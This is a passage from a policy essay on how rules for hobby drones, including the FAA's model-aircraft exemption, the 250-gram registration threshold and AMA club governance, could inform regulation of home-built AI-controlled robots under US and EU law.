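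Congress left the FAA free to act against anyone who endangered the national airspace. In its 2014 interpretation, the FAA read this power as also covering danger to people and property on the ground, and listed existing rules it might enforce, such as those on careless flying and dropped objects. The agency could therefore punish a qualifying hobbyist after a dangerous flight, but could not impose new requirements on them beforehand.

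The 2015 rule required hobbyists to register for the first time. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), they had to pay $5 and give the FAA their names and their physical, mailing and email addresses. Those who didn't register risked fines and up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a model flyer from the Washington area, challenged the rule and represented himself.

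The FAA's main defense relied on its victory over Pirker. It argued that because a model aircraft is an aircraft, the old statute requiring aircraft to be registered had always covered it, and the agency was merely ending its practice of not enforcing that statute against hobbyists. The court disagreed because the rule created a new process, new fees and new penalties for people who had never had to deal with the FAA, which plainly made it a rule "regarding a model aircraft". The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety. The court accepted that it might, but said that only Congress could lift its ban on such rules, and took no position on whether it should.

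According to GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), the registration requirement for recreational drones was void from May 19, 2017, until Congress restored it in a defense law on December 12.

The exemption for clubs protected only flyers who met all five of its conditions, so it did not cover every newcomer with a camera drone. The D.C. Circuit explained this limit in a footnote to *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the decision in which Taylor also challenged Part 107 and lost. The registration rule had failed because it applied to everyone, including the flyers the exemption protected. In August 2017 the court had refused to hold the FAA in contempt for still applying registration to hobbyists outside the exemption.

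On this reading, a beginner who had never heard of the AMA had no exemption, so they fell under Part 107 and needed a pilot certificate to fly over the back garden. The AMA took the same view in its *More Education and Enforcement is Necessary for Unlicensed Commercial UAS* (2018), and added that many recreational pilots did not understand this.

In practice the exemption still got in the way of regulating almost everyone. Its conditions depended on how a person flew, which nobody can check when a drone is sold or registered. The same owner might qualify at a club field but not at the beach. Even GAO wrote that the FAA could not make new regulations for "recreational small UAS users", and mentioned the conditions only afterward. By 2018 the FAA estimated that more than 1 million small drones were in private hands and expected over 2 million in 2019, according to *Senate poised to repeal model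 aircraft protections*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

The FAA wanted Congress to repeal the exemption in section 336. *FAA Pushes for Repeal of Section 336 and More Authority Over Recreational Operators* (McNabb, 2018) reports that Angela Stubblefield, an FAA security official, told a House roundtable in July 2018 that the section was "the fundamental barrier" to registering and identifying all drones. Representative Mark Sanford had proposed a compromise, described in the law firm Wiley's *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, that would have tightened the exemption for traditional modelers and put other recreational drones in a separate class with additional rules. Representative Peter DeFazio objected that another category would prolong the confusion among people who were mostly not pilots.

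The House voted 398 to 23 that September for a bill repealing section 336, and the replacement described in the background section became law in October. The AMA protested that the new 400-foot ceiling would end flights its members had made safely for decades. "We are not the problem," its interim director said. The complaint was fair, since long-standing members lost freedoms largely because of people who had never joined. But the repeal settled the FAA's authority, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld Remote ID in *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*.

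A legislature that wants to exempt today's robot hobbyists could apply this lesson by tying the exemption to something a seller or inspector can check and giving it an end date. Robot clubs and open-source projects would then have to argue for renewal, but the debate would take place before a million newcomers came to rely on rules meant for a few thousand people.

### European law for a robot at home

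The European Union has more law that fits a hobby robot than the United States does, and most of it applies before anyone gets hurt. The Machinery Regulation, which will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves. That is broad enough to include a servo arm. The regulation excludes weapons and most means of transport by air, water and rail. It also excludes some household appliances and computer equipment that other safety laws cover, so the maker of a small talking robot could argue about which law applies.

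A manufacturer has to assess the risks, design against them and declare that the machine complies. Manufacturers can usually make this assessment themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that an outside body must do it for six high-risk categories. Two of these concern machine learning. The European Parliament describes them as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines with such components built in.

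Under this wording, an AI model that stops a hobby robot arm when the camera shows a hand nearby performs a safety function, while one that only picks up a red block does not. A company that adds an AI safety stop may therefore face an outside assessment that it would avoid by selling the same arm without one. Many hobby models also stop learning before they are installed, so companies could argue that their behavior is not "self-evolving."

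The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, defined a manufacturer to include anyone who builds a machine "for his or her own use", as the 2006 directive already did. The final regulation kept the idea. Read literally, it requires a person who prints and assembles an SO-101 at home to prepare technical documents and declare that the arm is safe. But it exempts a non-professional who substantially modifies a machine for personal use. Someone who buys a finished arm and replaces all its software therefore has fewer duties than someone who builds the identical arm from parts. Inspectors seem unlikely to enforce this difference in private homes.

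Other EU laws fill in around the Machinery Regulation:

- The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products, including software, to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. Most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027, though makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026.
- The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, covers consumer products and risks that more specific laws miss. It requires companies to consider a product's learning and predictive functions where relevant.
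- The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets injured people claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness, provided they show a defect, the damage and the link between them. It treats software as a product, even when the software runs on a remote server.
- The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Developers of free and open-source AI systems escape most of it too, unless a system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the act's transparency rules.

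The AI Act's personal exemption covers only users, so a hobbyist who trains a model and gives it to others may count as a provider. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and publishing the weights removes only some of them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so a drafter should check the current dates.

### American law for the same robot

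The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can act on almost any article, or part of one, sold for use in a home, but it doesn't approve robots before sale. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. It has no power over how owners use their robots, and it is unclear whether a downloaded model counts as an "article".

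Radio rules apply earlier but address interference, not injury. A company normally needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before selling a device that emits radio energy. Hobbyists don't need it for up to five devices they build for personal use, as long as they don't market them or build them from a kit. The FCC had to decide how much home building to allow long before hobby robots existed, and it chose a numerical limit that is easy to state.

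Under state law, a person who sets a robot on someone commits assault or another ordinary crime, whether a person or an AI chose the robot's path. State weapons laws have more gaps. Oregon and Wisconsin ban weaponized drones, but the bans apply only to aircraft, so they don't cover a rover with the same weapon. A Massachusetts bill first filed in 2023 would cover both robots and drones with mounted weapons.

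Two measures from 2025 directly address liability for harm involving AI. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Both would matter if a robot hurt someone, though neither is specifically about robots.

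| Law | Whom it mainly binds | When a hobbyist builds the robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer, importer, distributor | The builder can count as the manufacturer, even for personal use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of connected products and commercial software | Covers purchased parts and software, but not a robot that never goes on the market |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer, seller, online marketplace | Covers consumer kits and parts on sale, but not the private build |
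| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, components and commercial software; importers | A builder who neither sells the robot nor uses it commercially has a defense |
| EU AI Act | Model and system providers; professional users | Personal use brings no duties, but sharing an AI system may |
| US consumer product law | Manufacturer, importer, distributor, retailer | Covers kits and parts on sale, but not the private build |
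| US radio rules | Manufacturer, importer, seller; users who cause interference | Up to five non-kit devices need no authorization |
| US state negligence law | Anyone who carelessly causes harm | Applies to the builder in full |

In both places, then, the owner of a home-built robot mostly answers to other people after something has gone wrong. In *Grounding Innovation*, Ravich (2018) argued that this system would have been better for commercial drones. He thought regulators acted on "ephemeral fears rather than data" when they made operators ask permission, and should have allowed flights in general and dealt with reckless operators case by case. Ravich had been general counsel to a drone company, but he was right about the delay. Congress told the FAA to integrate commercial drones by September 2015, and Part 107 arrived almost a year late. The wait kept cautious businesses from flying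 but did not stop less scrupulous ones.

Dealing with misconduct afterward requires finding the person responsible, which was difficult with drones. Some people GAO interviewed noted that in most unsafe flights, nobody recovers the drone or locates its pilot. A guest injured by a hobbyist's robot arm knows whose it is. Ravich's approach therefore suits a fixed hobby arm better than it suited drones, but it becomes less suitable once a robot can leave the house.

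### Who answers when no one is steering

Drone law has usually made a specific person responsible. Under Part 107, every flight has a remote pilot in command, who is responsible for it even if software holds the aircraft steady. This rule becomes awkward to apply when one employee supervises many drones that fly themselves.

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on August 7, 2025, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight without a certificated pilot for each aircraft. The operating organization would hold a permit or certificate, an operations supervisor would be in charge of its flights, and flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Manufacturers would have to declare that their aircraft meet accepted standards. As drones do more by themselves, the rule depends more on the organization having set them up properly.

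The FAA had not published the final Part 108 rule by December 3, 2026. The rule had been under White House review since July 10 and was legally due by December 7, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had already missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

Hobbyists can't copy most of this arrangement. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) names emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics as the fields that would benefit, and organizations in those fields can appoint supervisors. A hobbyist would be the organization, the supervisor and the coordinator at once. But the distinction between setting a machine up and being ready to stop it is still useful at home. If an owner sets up a robot to tidy the kitchen at seven every morning, a rule could require that somebody awake and nearby be able to stop it.

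Another part of the proposal would be a poor model. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to Part 108 drones. Ryan lists exceptions around airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on the idea in January 2026. Pilots can at least buy a transmitter and learn the rule, but a similar rule for robots would shift responsibility to visitors and small children, who never agreed to share a room with one.

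### A burn at a hobbyist's desk

Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio assembles a robotic arm from a kit, rents access to a language model and downloads a free control program that a stranger posted. A friend is sitting at the desk when the hobbyist tells the arm to clear it. The model calls one function to grip a mug and another to move it to a tray. An error in the downloaded program removes the speed limit on one joint, so the arm swings the mug too fast and spills hot coffee, which burns the friend's hand.

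The friend's easiest claim is for negligence against the hobbyist. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would have let a barely tested program lift hot coffee beside a guest. The hobbyist could answer that the arm had safely moved an empty mug fifty times. That record helps a little, but it also suggests the hobbyist knew the test called for an empty mug. Home insurance often covers accidental injuries to guests, so an insurer might pay and then try to recover the money from the other parties.

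A claim against the kit's manufacturer or seller would need a defect in the kit, but the motors moved as programmed. The friend's best argument is probably that an arm sold for AI control should have a speed limit that downloaded software can't remove, or at least a warning about hot liquids. The manufacturer would reply that it sold sound parts and the hobbyist combined them badly. American courts are generally reluctant to hold a component supplier liable for somebody else's design unless the component was defective or the supplier helped integrate it.

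The AI company's model chose to move the mug to a tray, which was a reasonable enough way to clear a desk. The claim against the company would be stronger if the model had sent the gripper through the friend's hand while the camera showed the hand clearly. American courts have not settled whether a model's output is a product or a service, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The AI company's terms of use would not bind the friend, who never accepted them, but they might stop the hobbyist from recovering from the company whatever the hobbyist had to pay the friend.

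The stranger who wrote the faulty code that caused the burn is the least likely to pay for it. The program was free, its license probably disclaims liability, and the author may be anonymous or abroad. A court might also doubt that someone who shares hobby code owes a duty to the guests of everyone who downloads it.

The friend would have somewhat better prospects in the EU, under the new Product Liability Directive. The rented model would count as a product, and a court could order companies to disclose evidence and could presume a defect if the technology made one excessively difficult to prove. The directive doesn't cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the stranger would still escape liability. But the kit's manufacturer would be liable for the error if it had included the same program in the box.

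That difference rewards companies for selling a bare arm and leaving buyers to find the software. To reduce the incentive, a rule could treat sellers as having supplied a particular program if they advertise the arm as ready for it. This would be harsh on a shop that merely lists compatible software, so the duty should probably apply only when the seller recommends a specific version.

The simplest rule for the injured friend would make the person who turns on AI control answer for the result, whichever model produced the movement. Many American states already make dog owners pay for bites, even though the dog decided to bite. Hobbyists could reasonably object that a desktop arm is less dangerous than a dog, and that suppliers would have less reason to improve their products. The second objection is more serious. To meet it, the rule would have to let owners recover money from a supplier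 whose part, program or model was at fault, and require companies to hand over the relevant records when owners make such a claim. The rule should also keep the owner responsible when a guest gives the order, since the owner decided to let the robot obey anyone in the room.

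## Choosing which devices a rule covers

A rule also needs a boundary so that people don't have to register every toy. The FAA separates small drones by weight and by use. Hobbyists don't have to register drones under 250 grams (0.55 pounds), and recreational flights are treated separately from those under Part 107. The 250-gram limit came from a short calculation based on very little data, and manufacturers have since designed some of their most popular drones to weigh just under it.

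### The calculation behind 250 grams

In October 2015 the FAA set up a task force of 25 companies and associations, including DJI, Walmart, the AMA and an airline pilots' union, to advise on registration. The group had less than 30 days to do this and met for three days. Members considered basing the rule on speed, payload, equipment or the ability to fly autonomously, according to the FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015). They chose weight because it would be easy for owners to understand, and they hoped this would encourage compliance.

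Weight matters mainly because a heavier drone hits harder when it falls, so the members first chose an impact energy. A British defense study, which they found through a 2012 report by the research organization MITRE, suggested that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 percent chance of killing someone it hits on the head. That is about the energy an 8-kilogram weight has after falling one meter.

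To convert the energy into a weight, they assumed that the drone fails in the air and drops. It speeds up until the drag of the air balances its weight, and from then on falls at a constant speed *v*:

*mg* = ½*ρACv*²

Here *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), *ρ* is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), *A* is the area facing the ground and *C* is the drag coefficient, which depends on the drone's shape. The energy of the impact is ½*mv*². Combining the two equations gives:

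*E* = *m*²*g* / (*ρAC*)

The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square meters (10 by 20 centimeters) and a drag coefficient of 0.3. With *E* set at 80 joules, the mass is 0.245 kilograms, or about 250 grams, and the drone falls at about 57 miles per hour. Energy rises with the square of the mass, so a drone of the same size with twice the mass hits with four times the energy.

The members then estimated how often a 250-gram drone would kill someone on the ground, using five inputs:

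| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in flight | 1 per 100 hours | Assumption |
| Area under the falling drone | 0.02 m² | Assumed dimensions |
| People on the ground | 10,000 per square mile, or 0.0039 per m² | Chosen to represent a fairly dense city |
| Share of people outdoors and exposed | 20 percent | Assumption |
| Chance that a hit kills | 30 percent | The British study |

Multiplying the area by the density of exposed people gives about one hit per 64,000 failures. Three in ten hits are fatal, so there is one death per 214,000 failures. At one failure per 100 flight hours, that means one death in about 21 million flight hours, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The task force judged this risk reasonable after comparing it with an acceptable risk of about 1 × 10⁻⁹ for airlines and an actual risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for private and other general aviation.

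### How much of it was guesswork

Only the 30 percent came from a study, and it may be the weakest of the five numbers. In *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, two DJI employees, Stockwell and Schulman (2016), traced the curve behind it through four layers of reports, each of which had copied it from the one before, to a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war. That study extrapolated from data on small objects, such as steel balls weighing less than 10 grams, to lumps of concrete weighing up to 50 kilograms. It also assumed that the war had destroyed the hospitals, so it counted even superficial wounds as 10 percent fatal.

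Police use of beanbag rounds and plastic bullets suggests a much lower risk. These rounds carry roughly 160 to 250 joules, and the curve predicts that 80 to 95 percent of the people they hit would die. In a US Justice Department study that Stockwell and Schulman cite, they caused 782 injuries and eight deaths, a death rate of about 1 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because police usually aim at the body and the 80-joule figure is for a blow to the head.

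The authors also thought the drag coefficient of 0.3 was too low, since that is typical of a sports car and a quadcopter is not streamlined. With a coefficient of 1, the same 80 joules would allow a drone of about 450 grams. They argued for a limit of around 2 kilograms, which would have benefited their employer, whose standard Phantom 3 weighed 1,216 grams according to Make: (2015), a magazine for hobby builders.

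A real fall supports the task force on this point. ASSURE recorded the 249-gram drone falling at 29.5 meters per second after it hit the Salesforce Tower. At that speed it had 108 joules of kinetic energy, well above the 80 the limit was meant to represent. With the drag that Stockwell and Schulman proposed, a drone of that weight would have fallen at about 14 meters per second. One fall after a collision can't establish the drag coefficient of every quadcopter, but it shows that a drone can weigh less than 250 grams and still exceed 80 joules.

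A larger problem is that the risk formula hardly depends on weight. Even if a Phantom-sized drone covers five times the area and kills everyone it hits, the formula gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, still about 60 times lower than the general aviation figure. The other inputs matter far more. Stockwell and Schulman put plausible high and low values into a similar formula, and the results for an experienced pilot over an empty park and a beginner over a crowded beach differed by eleven orders of magnitude. The 250-gram limit therefore came from the decision to use 80 joules, not from a calculation showing that drones become dangerous at that weight.

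The formula also covers only the risk to people on the ground. The task force left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them, though they were the main cause of public alarm. In these collisions, most of the energy comes from the airplane's speed. A collision between a hovering 249-gram drone and an airplane traveling at 70 meters per second (157 miles per hour) involves about 610 joules.

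The task force openly reported its members' disagreements about the limit. Some thought 250 grams would cover toys and discredit the registration program, others wanted no exemption at all, and several asked for more time or a later review. They agreed that the limit was "for registration purposes only" and that the FAA should not reuse it to restrict flights unless safety required doing so. Even so, within about a year the limit had appeared in a draft European regulation and in reports of planned Canadian rules, as Stockwell and Schulman complained.

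### Drones designed to weigh 249 grams

When the task force met, a drone of this weight was a toy. In October 2019 DJI announced the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams, carried a stabilized camera and had its weight printed on the side. Digital Camera World's *Stop moaning… drone pilots were wrong to complain about regulations* explains that the Mavic Mini replaced the 300-gram Spark as DJI's entry-level model. Autel, a competitor, fitted a 50-megapixel camera to a drone of the same weight. DJI doesn't sell the larger battery for its Mini 3 Pro in Europe, presumably because it would push the drone over the limit. The company seems to aim at other limits too, since the Mavic 3 Cine weighs 899 grams and the next European class ends at 900.

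These drones are now a large part of the traffic. In A50, 708 of the 2,187 drones that ASSURE could sort by weight, or 32.4 percent, were in the lightest class, under 0.55 pounds, and that class was growing. The most common model was the 249-gram Mini 4 Pro. It was still first in A83 in 2025, with 19 percent of detected drones, according to Unmanned Airspace. The A83 researchers also described the Air 3, Air 2S and Air 3S as lighter than 0.55 pounds, which would bring the lightest class's share to 46 percent, but that total is wrong because A50 lists the Air 3 at 720 grams and the Air 2S at 595. The true share may still be higher than 19 percent, because other light models exist and hobbyists don't need Remote ID on a drone that is exempt from registration.

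The weight limit rewarded manufacturers for making a safer product, since a 249-gram drone hits a bystander less hard than a Phantom would. It did nothing to make pilots more careful, so whether it worked depends on its purpose. In A50, the Mini 3 Pro, usually sold in a 249-gram version, was one of three models that pilots flew above 500 feet unusually often. And because owners of light drones are exempt from registration, the FAA has no list it can use to contact them.

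A weight threshold leaves little margin for error. DroneXL (2025) reported that DJI's Mini 5 Pro weighs 252 or 253 grams with its standard battery. On a strict reading, an American hobbyist would have to register it because it is two or three grams over the 250-gram threshold.

### Why Britain moved to 100 grams

Since January 1, 2026, Britain has required anyone who flies a drone weighing 100 grams or more outdoors to pass a free online test. The previous threshold was 250 grams. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) estimated in *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* that the change could affect up to 500,000 flyers.

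The CAA was concerned about what pilots knew, and did not argue that 100-gram drones had turned out to be deadly. The task force's formula gives only about 13 joules for a 100-gram drone of the same size. In a survey quoted in the CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document*, only 21 percent of drone users could name the 400-foot limit without prompting. A person can break that limit with a drone of any weight, so a threshold based on injuries to bystanders was a poor way to decide who should learn the rules.

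The old British rules also exempted "toys" from registration and testing, but owners and police both had trouble telling what counted as a toy. Weight is a more reliable criterion because owners can check it with a kitchen scale. Even so, about 75 percent of the consultation responses on replacing the toy exemption were negative, according to the CAA's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025). Model aircraft flyers sent 77 percent of the online responses. FPV UK, a hobby association, objected earlier that there was no evidence of widespread injuries or collisions involving drones under 250 grams. That was a good argument against new restrictions on flying, but a weaker one against requiring owners to take a free test.

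Britain added a second criterion for registering as an owner, which is whether the drone has a camera. T3 explains that owners have to register if their drone weighs at least 100 grams and has a camera, or at least 250 grams without one. The pilot of a 150-gram drone without a camera therefore has to take the test, but its owner doesn't have to register. This is more complicated than a single limit, but it matches each duty to a reason, since a camera adds a privacy risk without making a falling drone more dangerous.

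### When the motive decides

In the United States, the 250-gram exemption applies only to recreational flights. The realtor in the FAA's 2014 example would therefore have to register even a 249-gram drone and hold a Part 107 certificate. A hobbyist taking the same photographs would need neither, though both flights would pose the same danger to the neighbors.

An unpaid flight can still fall outside the recreational exception. The law limits the exception to flights made "strictly for recreational purposes", and the FAA's examples of non-recreational flights include filming a high school football game for the school's website and surveying a coastline as a volunteer for a charity. A man who flies over his own roof for fun and notices a loose tile has made a recreational flight, but he probably needs a pilot certificate if he flies again to inspect the tile.

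Nobody can tell from the outside whether a flight is recreational. Remote ID doesn't reveal why someone is flying, so the ASSURE researchers had to guess from clues. They assumed that expensive models with thermal cameras were commercial, that weekend flights were mostly recreational, and that flights in neat parallel lines were for mapping.

The test has some merit because it spares casual hobbyists an exam written for professionals, and professionals may also have clients pressing them to fly in poor conditions. But the danger to other people comes from the flight, whatever its purpose. Of the two collisions with aircraft described earlier, one involved a hobby flight and the other a flight reportedly made for work.

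European rules sort most small drones by weight, built-in features and how close they fly to people, and generally don't distinguish between recreational and commercial flights. Britain inherited this system, and in 2025 the CAA recommended letting approved drones of up to 900 grams fly over people not involved in the flight. It considered the extra risk tolerable because these drones have to meet higher product standards. It is much easier for a police officer to check a drone's label and see whether people are underneath than to find out why the pilot is flying it.

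A purpose test would work even worse for robots. A desktop arm might stack blocks for fun on Sunday and pack soap for its owner's online shop on Monday, with the same guests in the room. The EU's AI Act already uses this kind of test to exempt personal, non-professional use. That may be reasonable for a law that regulates professional users, but a rule meant to protect people near the arm should apply to both uses.

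### Measuring a robot's ability to injure

A regulator could apply the 250-gram drone limit to robots, but it would cover nearly every robot. Reachy Mini would be covered because it weighs 1.5 kilograms, even though it can't grip or travel. Mass was a usable measure of risk for drones because any of them might fall from a great height, but a robot arm clamped to a desk won't.

Impact energy is a better guide. Suppose an arm like the SO-101 swings half a kilogram, including whatever it is holding, at 1.5 meters per second. Its energy is ½ × 0.5 × 1.5², or about 0.6 joules, less than a hundredth of the 80-joule figure. The same mass would have to move at about 40 miles per hour to reach 80 joules.

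A humanoid robot that weighs 25 kilograms, slightly less than Unitree's R1, and stands about 1.2 meters tall has its center of mass about 60 centimeters above the floor. If the robot falls over, its center of mass drops by around 50 centimeters. That releases 25 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 123 joules, which is about one and a half times the task force's figure. A person in the way would absorb only part of this energy, but a small child could take much of it on the head. Limiting the robot's walking speed would not remove this energy, and cutting power to its legs in an emergency might make it fall.

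The 80-joule line would still exempt some worrying machines. Unitree's 19-kilogram robot dog carries only 38 joules at its top speed of two meters per second, but it could easily knock over a toddler. The 80-joule line is based on estimates of the chance of death from a blow to the head, but most people would want a rule for household robots to prevent broken wrists and crushed fingers as well.

Factories use a stricter measure. Collaborative robots are industrial arms designed to work beside people without a fence. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, limits the force and pressure they can put on different parts of the body. When a robot traps someone, the force limit is 65 newtons on the face and 140 on a hand or finger. Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag. The limits are meant to keep contact close to the point where pain begins.

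A small arm might pass. If a joint produces 2 newton-meters of torque, a plausible figure for a hobby servo, it pushes with about 7 newtons 30 centimeters from the joint. A finger caught 2 centimeters from the joint would feel 100 newtons, which is still below the force limit, although a sharp edge could exceed the pressure limit. The humanoid would fail by a wide margin, because if a person's body absorbed all 123 joules of its energy within 5 centimeters, the average force would be almost 2,500 newtons.

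Force is more directly related to injury than weight is, and a manufacturer can test whether a robot stays within force limits. A hobbyist with a 3D printer usually can't, and the measured force changes with the gripper, the power supply and the object the robot holds. The pain limits also come from tests on adults, so a rule for homes would need lower values for children.

### A weak arm and a stove

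All of these measurements cover only harm that the robot does directly. But an arm too weak to bruise anyone can still burn down a house by turning on a stove. Turning the knob a quarter turn against a resistance of 0.1 newton-meters takes about 0.16 joules, roughly a five-hundredth of 80 joules. If the knob controls a 2-kilowatt burner, the burner then gives off 80 joules every 0.04 seconds for as long as it stays on.

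The 250-gram limit has the same gap for collisions with aircraft, because the airplane supplies most of the energy. At home, the energy might come from a heater, a car or a gas line. Even without a robot arm, a language model could turn on a space heater under a curtain by using a relay, an electrically operated switch that hardly moves. Other dangers involve almost no energy, such as unlocking the front door or putting the wrong pills in a cup.

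Three other kinds of threshold address parts of this problem. One would cover any robot that can move around. Mobility is easy to see, and it separates robots that only visitors encounter from those that can reach strangers. But this threshold would treat a palm-sized rover more strictly than a fixed arm next to a stove, and an owner can bolt an arm to a cart in an afternoon, as XLeRobot's builders do.

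Another rule would depend on what the robot carries or controls, as the British registration rule does with cameras. A list could include blades, heating elements, lasers, anything that fires a projectile, and relays wired to household current or gas. Such a list is easy to apply to a tool screwed onto the arm but harder to apply to a gripper, which can pick up a knife, so it would have to cover what the owner sets the robot up to handle.

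The last threshold would be whether the AI model can act without a person's approval. Only this threshold singles out AI control, and it would cover the arm that cooks breakfast while everyone is asleep. It is also the hardest to define, because a person can practically approve function calls and programs, but not a vision-language-action model's stream of joint angles. The owner can also change the approval setting in software in a moment, and people who have clicked "yes" fifty times tend to stop reading the requests.

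The 249-gram drone suggests a way to compare these options: ask what a company would sell to stay just outside the rule.

| Threshold | Small desktop arm | 25-kilogram humanoid | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 grams | Covered | Covered | Almost none for a useful robot |
| 80 joules | Exempt, at about 0.6 | Covered, at about 123 in a fall | A lighter or shorter robot |
| Factory force limits | Probably exempt | Covered | Weaker motors, padding |
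| Can move about | Exempt | Covered | Selling the wheeled base separately |
| Dangerous attachment | Exempt until the owner adds one | Exempt until the owner adds one | Leaving the tool out of the box |
| Acts without approval | Depends on the settings | Depends on the settings | An "approve everything" button |

Limits on energy and force do best on this test, because the easiest way to avoid the rule is to build a gentler robot. Adding an "approve everything" button would leave the robot just as dangerous while making it seem safer.

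### Kit, finished robot or use

A rule based on these thresholds could apply to the kit, the finished robot or what the owner does with it. Kits are the easiest to regulate because fairly few companies sell them. But a kit's danger depends on what the buyer adds, and a strict rule could lead sellers to offer loose parts instead. The six servos in an SO-101 are also used in toy cars and camera mounts, so it would make little sense to regulate each one as a robot.

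The danger comes from the finished robot, which a manufacturer can test if it sells the robot complete. Only the owner could test a home-built robot, and the owner may change its gripper one day and its AI model the next. For a similar problem, factory safety rules require an assessment of the whole installation, including the tool and the workpiece, because an arm that is safe when empty may not be safe holding a blade. But it would be unrealistic to ask a hobbyist to repeat a formal assessment after every change.

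Only a rule about use can address the risk at the stove. It should depend on facts someone could establish afterward, such as whether the robot was handling something hot, who was within reach and whether anyone was there to stop it. The owner's reason for running it should not matter. Nobody is going to inspect kitchens routinely, so inspection would rarely prevent harm, but careful owners would know what to avoid and courts would have a standard to apply when a guest gets burned.

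A workable division would set limits on force and energy, including the energy of a fall, for companies that sell complete robots or full kits. Owners, whether they bought or built the robot, would need an adult nearby who can stop it whenever it works with heat, blades, household current or gas, or operates around other people's children. An ordinary desktop arm moving blocks would then need no paperwork. The supervision rule would apply if the owner asked the same arm to make tea, and the owner could tell this from the task rather than from the arm's weight.

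The regulator should publish each limit with its purpose, the assumptions behind it and a date for review. A limit chosen to prevent crushed fingers would be a bad way to decide who has to take a safety test, as the 250-gram drone limit was in Britain. The 2015 task force published its assumptions, which allowed people outside the group to discover that a rule for hobby drones rested partly on estimates of who would survive a nuclear war.

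## Giving hobby clubs a part in the rules

A force limit or a supervision rule does little good if owners have never heard of it. For decades, American model flyers learned the rules from clubs, with little government involvement. The clubs' national association, the AMA, has written safety guidelines since its founding in 1936, and federal law still gives such organizations a formal role. Hobby robotics also has communities, but most have few ways to enforce rules.

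### How the AMA governed its members

The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) has a one-page safety code. The version in force since 2018, reprinted in the *AMA Member Safety Handbook* (2023), bans reckless flying, flying after drinking, and flying directly over unprotected people, moving vehicles or occupied buildings. Outdoors, a powered model must stay at least 25 feet from everyone except the pilot and helpers, unless it is taking off, landing or competing under special rules. Some of the code repeats the law. In *Model Aircraft*, a chapter for lawyers, Ravich notes that an earlier version's ban on careless or reckless flying is nearly identical to the federal rule for piloted aircraft.

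The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) adds requirements for riskier aircraft. A member who wants to fly a jet turbine model alone must first prove competence and get a waiver. Models over 55 pounds must go through a program that covers their design, construction and inspection. Autopilots are allowed, but the pilot must remain in direct control, keep the aircraft in sight and be able to override the automation at all times. According to *District I* (2014), a column in the AMA's magazine *Model Aviation*, a committee of members wrote the autopilot policy by listing what could go wrong and finding ways to reduce each risk, and it revises its guidelines as the technology changes.

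At the field, a safety line separates flying from everyone not taking part. The AMA charters clubs but doesn't inspect their fields. Model Aviation's *In the Air* (2013) states that the AMA "does not sanction, approve, or validate club fields", so the members present supervise the flying. Members also do most of the teaching, and an instructor who signs up a beginner must confirm that the student has read and accepted the code.

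Insurance gives members a financial reason to comply. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Membership Manual 2015* describes liability cover of up to $2.5 million per accident for flying "in accordance with the AMA safety code(s)", on top of any home insurance. A cheaper membership covered up to $500,000, but only for quiet models that weighed two pounds or less and could not exceed 60 miles per hour. Under the AMA's form for beginners, a pilot who breaks the code loses cover for the resulting damage. Taken literally, that would leave some victims without compensation, since many accidents involve a broken rule.

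As a last resort, the AMA's governing council can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, after written charges, at least 30 days' notice and a hearing. Nearly everyone in a chartered club must belong to the AMA, so an expelled member also loses the club field. Losing the field is a serious penalty for someone whose airplane needs a runway, but not for someone whose camera drone can take off from a driveway.

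### Evidence that the clubs kept flying safe

In *Prepared Statement of Richard Hanson*, Hanson (2015) told Congress on behalf of the AMA that the system worked and that the association's members had "an unparalleled safety record". He gave no accident rate for members or anyone else.

In *Safety Comes First!*, a column in the magazine of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), Preston (1982) counted 47 insurance claims for 1981. Models hit vehicles in 25 cases, people in 12 and buildings in eight. The AMA's *Annual Insurance Report* (2008) gives a similar total, around 45 claims a year, about 30 of them for property damage. It puts injury claims at 15 a year in one place and 20 in another. Of roughly 400 claims over several years, 12 to 15 involved very serious injuries, and the report lists one death, caused by the blades of a model helicopter.

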